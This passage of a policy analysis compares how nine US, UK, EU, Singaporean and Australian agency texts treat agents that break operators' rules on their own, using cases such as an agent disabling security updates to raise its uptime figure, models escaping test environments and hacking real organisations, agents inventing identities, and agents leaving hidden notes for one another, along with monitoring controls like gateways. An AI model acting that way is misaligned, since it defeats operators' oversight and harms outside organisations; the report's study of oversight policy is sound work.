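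Singapore's cyber agency was in a similar position, even though it had excluded AI safety. Its annex includes an OWASP entry on misaligned and deceptive agents, which fairly describes the agent with the invented identities. If an agency left its document unchanged, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had ignored the incidents.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers on 2 August, two days before AISI's disclosure. The timing was a coincidence, as the AI Act had set the date in 2024, but it let the Office question developers about such behaviour almost as soon as the public learned of it. In November, ENISA was still warning mainly about faster attackers.

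The same caution will apply to CAISI's work in the United States. NIST proposed its security overlays for agents in August 2025, almost a year before the incidents, so publication of the overlays alone wouldn't show that the incidents influenced them. A control to stop an organisation's own agents from attacking outsiders would be better evidence, because NIST's early work on agents was mainly about protecting the organisation that runs them.

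## Why the agencies gave different answers

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. It covers agents that break their operators' rules when nobody has told them to, and is the most recent of the nine main documents from the four jurisdictions. The table compares how the nine documents deal with the third version of the uptime example, in which an agent decides on its own to turn off security updates to improve its uptime figure. A "specific" control makes sense only against this kind of shortcut, while a "general" one limits the damage whatever the cause.

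| Issuer, text and date | Intended reader | Legal force | Scope statement | Threat list | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, AI cyber security code, January 2025 | Organisations that build or run AI | Voluntary | Unclear | No | General |
| European Commission, code for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary, with binding duties behind it | Yes, as a source of larger risks | Yes | Specific |
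| NIST, request for information, January 2026 | Agent developers, deployers and security researchers | None | Yes, if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability | Yes, by name | None, because NIST was asking for them |
| IMDA, agent framework, January 2026 | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, as an unauthorised action | General, plus tests of policy compliance |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, joint guidance, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, by name | Both |
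| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, addendum, June 2026 | System owners | Voluntary | Unclear, because it excludes "AI safety" | Yes, in a list from OWASP | General, plus checks for deception |
| ENISA, note on frontier AI, July 2026 | Policymakers and organisations that face attacks | Advisory | Unclear | No | General |
| NCSC, interim advice, August 2026 | Organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy | Voluntary | Yes | Partly, as an unexpected reading of a goal | General |
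| NIST, NSA and CISA, key practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Voluntary | Yes, if the action is significant | Yes, as an "uninstructed" action | Mostly general |

None of these texts legally binds the company with the server agent, so legal force explains little about why the agencies' answers differ. Each agency's mandate, its ties to an AI institute or its government's politics might explain more.

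### What the October text covers

The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so the title doesn't refer only to systems that surpass people. CAISI wrote the text under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center.

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or safeguards, including implicit policies. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore don't treat prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as the primary cause of a control incident. CAISI's first technical post on agents covered only hijacking, which this definition largely excludes.

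The uptime shortcut fits the definition if the company considers it significant. Nobody directed the agent to turn off updates, and company rules required prompt patching. If the server had refused the command, the event would probably count as a "near-miss", an occurrence that posed a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The ambiguous instruction is harder to classify because an operator who said "don't let this server go down" arguably did direct the agent to block restarts. Whether the operator or the agent was at fault then depends on what "uninstructed" means.

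In a footnote, the agencies also explain how their definition relates to cyber security. An AI system is "the source of a control incident", while a system or information is "the target of a cybersecurity incident". An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission causes a control incident even if it breaches no computer's security.

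Anthropic told NIST in the spring that official definitions of an incident didn't fit an authorised agent that does harm, and asked for a shared vocabulary. The October text builds on the incident guide that Anthropic criticised and adds a new term. Anthropic's comments may have had some influence, though the summer's incidents were probably reason enough. Johnson (2026) noted in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported models that escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

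The recommended controls, which protect outsiders from the operator's own agents, are further evidence that the incidents influenced the agencies' advice. The agencies advise operators to send an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, ideally with a strict list of permitted destinations, and to look for hidden channels through which agents could leave notes for one another. The agents in the British test had left such notes in public.

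### Mandate

If the agencies' mandates explained their different answers, those that defend networks would write about attackers, and those that test or regulate AI models would write about how models behave. The EU fits this pattern well, since its AI Office deals with loss of control and ENISA writes about hackers. Britain's AI Security Institute also fits, since it tests models and has studied misalignment throughout its existence.

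Legal scope doesn't explain the American agencies' answers. CISA works under one of the narrower legal definitions, yet in May it joined the NSA in signing a document that lists goal misalignment. NIST has a broad mandate, but its published work on agents in 2025 was about hijacking. ENISA's founding law is broader than CISA's, yet ENISA has written less about misbehaving agents.

The agencies' answers may differ more because of habit than law. A security agency might take an interest in an agent's misbehaviour whenever that misbehaviour makes a system easier to attack, which is how France's ANSSI reasons. This would explain why the Five Eyes agencies chose security updates as their example, since unpatched servers are a familiar concern. If so, a cyber agency would cover the server agent but ignore the agent that surveys only happy customers.

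The May guidance fits that prediction poorly, because it covers shortcuts that defeat a goal's intention without creating a vulnerability. The October text fits it even less well, because CISA and the NSA agreed to cover unauthorised payments and machinery. They may have accepted this because their co-author, CAISSI, is not a security agency. If so, they were able to adopt a partner's wider view despite their mandates.

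In January, CAISI asked only about behaviour that might threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. In May, CISA signed guidance without that condition. CAISI had therefore set the narrower test, even though it has the wider mandate. The purposes of the two documents are a more likely explanation than the mandates of the two bodies. CAISI wanted comments it could use for technical guidelines, and a narrow question usually gets more usable answers. The May guidance was meant to warn a wide audience, so a strict boundary was less necessary.

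### Ties to AI institutes

If contact with AI researchers explained the different answers, the cyber agencies with the closest ties to an AI institute would say the most about misalignment.

The British government promised such a tie in February 2025, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the institute, has since introduced a joint blog post with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate their response. The post is about defending against attackers rather than misaligned models.

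At least one person at the institute, its security lead Tom Pepper, had a wider concern. In an interview for *Agentic AI raises national resilience questions for governments and enterprises* (Horton, 2026), he called for governance that recognises "autonomous behaviour as a critical risk". He didn't mention the NCSC, which co-wrote the guidance on goal misalignment less than three months later. Pepper is also a partner at a private firm, Avella Security, so his two jobs link the institute to industry rather than to the NCSC.

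The NCSC's writing also counts against a strong effect. Its May blog post didn't mention specification gaming or deception, although the institute had been working on misalignment for more than a year. The NCSC's August advice closely matched the weaknesses in the institute's July test, but the NCSC could have read about those in the public incident report.

In the United States, the ties within NIST are organisational. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI would run its AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. The laboratory produces NIST's main security standards, so CAISI has a direct way to get misbehaviour by uncompromised models covered in them. There is also some continuity of staff, as Peter Cihon, the contact for the January request, co-wrote the summary of the responses with Riggs and colleagues.

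CAISI's links with CISA and the NSA are older than that initiative. In November 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce on AI and national security that included both agencies. By October 2026 all three had agreed on one definition of a control incident. This is the best evidence that such links affected the agencies' answers, because the American text that deals most directly with misbehaving agents is the one an AI institute helped write.

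On the other hand, CISA and the NSA had already signed the May guidance, and no AI institute was among its authors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ended the guidance with a long reading list, which includes the British code of practice and NIST's risk management framework but nothing from an AI institute. It doesn't include CAISI's January request, which had used the term "specification gaming". The list is only a rough guide to what the drafters had read, but nothing in it suggests that an institute supplied the idea.

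The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's best-documented partner on misalignment was FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, rather than the country's AI Safety Institute. In October 2025, the agency and FAR.AI jointly described misalignment as a security threat. On its web page for the final guide, the agency thanks industry, government and international partners without naming them, so the institute may have contributed. Even so, the guide covers misaligned agents only in its annex. Outside experts may find it easier to influence a threat list than a scope statement, because a scope statement also determines which part of government is responsible for what.

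ENISA and the AI Office don't appear to have published anything together on agents, though they do have a formal channel, since the AI Act gave ENISA a permanent seat on a forum that advises the Commission. Of the four agencies, ENISA has the weakest visible tie and has written the least about misalignment, as this explanation predicts. But the causation could also run the other way, because an agency that considers misalignment another body's job has little reason to seek joint work on it.

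### The politics of 2026

US guidance on misalignment mostly did not shrink when the government turned against the language of AI safety. NIST dropped the subject from its risk profile in 2024 under President Biden, whose administration had founded the AI Safety Institute, and returned to it in 2026 under President Trump.

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the force was meant to address AI's security risks while keeping the United States competitive, and that CISA had no visible part in it. Less than two weeks later, CISA and its partners released their text on control incidents, so CISA's absence from the White House project evidently didn't prevent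 it from working on misbehaving agents.

Politics does seem to have affected the vocabulary. The agencies describe the problem as one of "control" and use the president's preferred name for the technology throughout. In January, NIST had also argued that security problems could slow the adoption of agents, which would otherwise advance "U.S. economic competitiveness". An official who wanted to work on misalignment under this administration could therefore present it as a matter of security or growth, with little need to use the word "safety".

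Britain is a poor test because its ministers never distanced themselves from AI safety. The government kept funding alignment research in 2026 but had not introduced an AI safety bill by January. It seems to have wanted to study the risk before legislating, and the NCSC's voluntary advice is consistent with that.

In the EU, political pressure favoured lighter rules. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The AI Office still gained its powers over developers of general-purpose models on schedule in August. The delay affected rules that would have applied to some companies that use agents, which worsened the shortage of advice for them, but it didn't change the duties behind the loss-of-control rules. It doesn't explain why ENISA wrote about attackers, because ENISA doesn't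 enforce the postponed duties.

Singapore offers the clearest comparison. Its cyber agency and IMDA answer to the same minister, so the political climate is unlikely to explain why they chose different scopes. Singapore has also kept "safety" in the name of its AI institute, so there is little sign that the word had become unwelcome there.

A more likely reason is that the two bodies divide the work between them, and IMDA's plans are consistent with this. Computer Weekly reported that IMDA is preparing guidelines for testing agent applications, based on its existing starter kit for testing applications built on language models. IMDA also calls its framework a "living document" and has asked companies for case studies. If a company submits one about an agent that disabled a safeguard to meet a target, IMDA could add a test for that behaviour without a change to the cyber agency's scope.

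### Dates, readers and borrowed lists

Some of the differences may simply reflect timing, since later texts tend to cover more. US agencies published a post on hijacking in January 2025, asked about uncompromised models a year later, and added a category of risk in May 2026 and a definition that October. The pattern is weaker across jurisdictions. The EU's code covered misalignment in July 2025, but ENISA's note omitted it a year later, two months after the Five Eyes guidance was published.

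The agencies wrote for different readers, which explains the differences in their controls better than the differences in their scope. Only a developer can change how a model is trained, so it makes sense that the EU's code asks developers to assess misalignment, while the NCSC's August advice to operators relies on containment. The May guidance divides its advice on testing and monitoring in much the same way. IMDA is an exception because it wrote for organisations that use agents but still recommended testing whether an agent obeys company policy.

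Borrowing from industry matters most in Singapore, where the cyber agency reproduced OWASP's threat list. If OWASP had left out misaligned agents, the annex might have contained nothing about them. The May guidance also refers readers to OWASP and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. However, the agencies evidently thought these lists were incomplete, as they warned that the lists focus on language models and that industry reports emphasise misuse of platforms "rather than threats unique to agentic AI".

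NIST's January category doesn't look borrowed from security lists either. In its request, NIST cited its own earlier work on hijacking, attacks on machine learning, misuse, risk management and secure software. "Specification gaming" is an AI research term that CAISI's staff would have known, and they had seen agents cheat in CAISI's own evaluations.

Another agency may have proposed the passage on goal misalignment in the joint guidance that CISA and the NSA signed. The most likely source is the Australian Signals Directorate, which published the guidance and in August applied the idea to the gym-booking case on its own. The two American signatures are therefore weaker evidence against explaining the agencies' different answers by their mandates than they first appear.

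The October text allows a comparison without Australia, but it adds an AI institute. CISA and the NSA don't appear to have covered misaligned agents in any guidance they wrote without Australia or an AI institute, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have covered the subject on their own.

Nine documents are too few to separate these causes, especially as some of them share authors. ENISA, for example, defends networks, has weak ties to the AI Office and writes largely for other defenders, any of which could explain its silence on misalignment equally well. The reasons officials have given publicly are too narrow to settle the question. In October the American agencies explained how a control incident differs from a cyber security incident, but not why they had decided to cover control incidents. Peter Kyle gave a reason for dropping bias from the British institute's work, which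 is a different subject. Singapore's cyber agency noted that some of its controls may help with AI safety, but that doesn't explain why it left safety out.

The NCSC's formal guidance on agents could provide better evidence. The NCSC says it is preparing that guidance with partners, whereas it seems to have written the August advice alone. If the AI Security Institute is one of those partners and the NCSC tells companies in the new guidance to test for specification gaming, the institute's involvement would be a plausible reason for the change, because the NCSC's mandate will probably be the same as in August.
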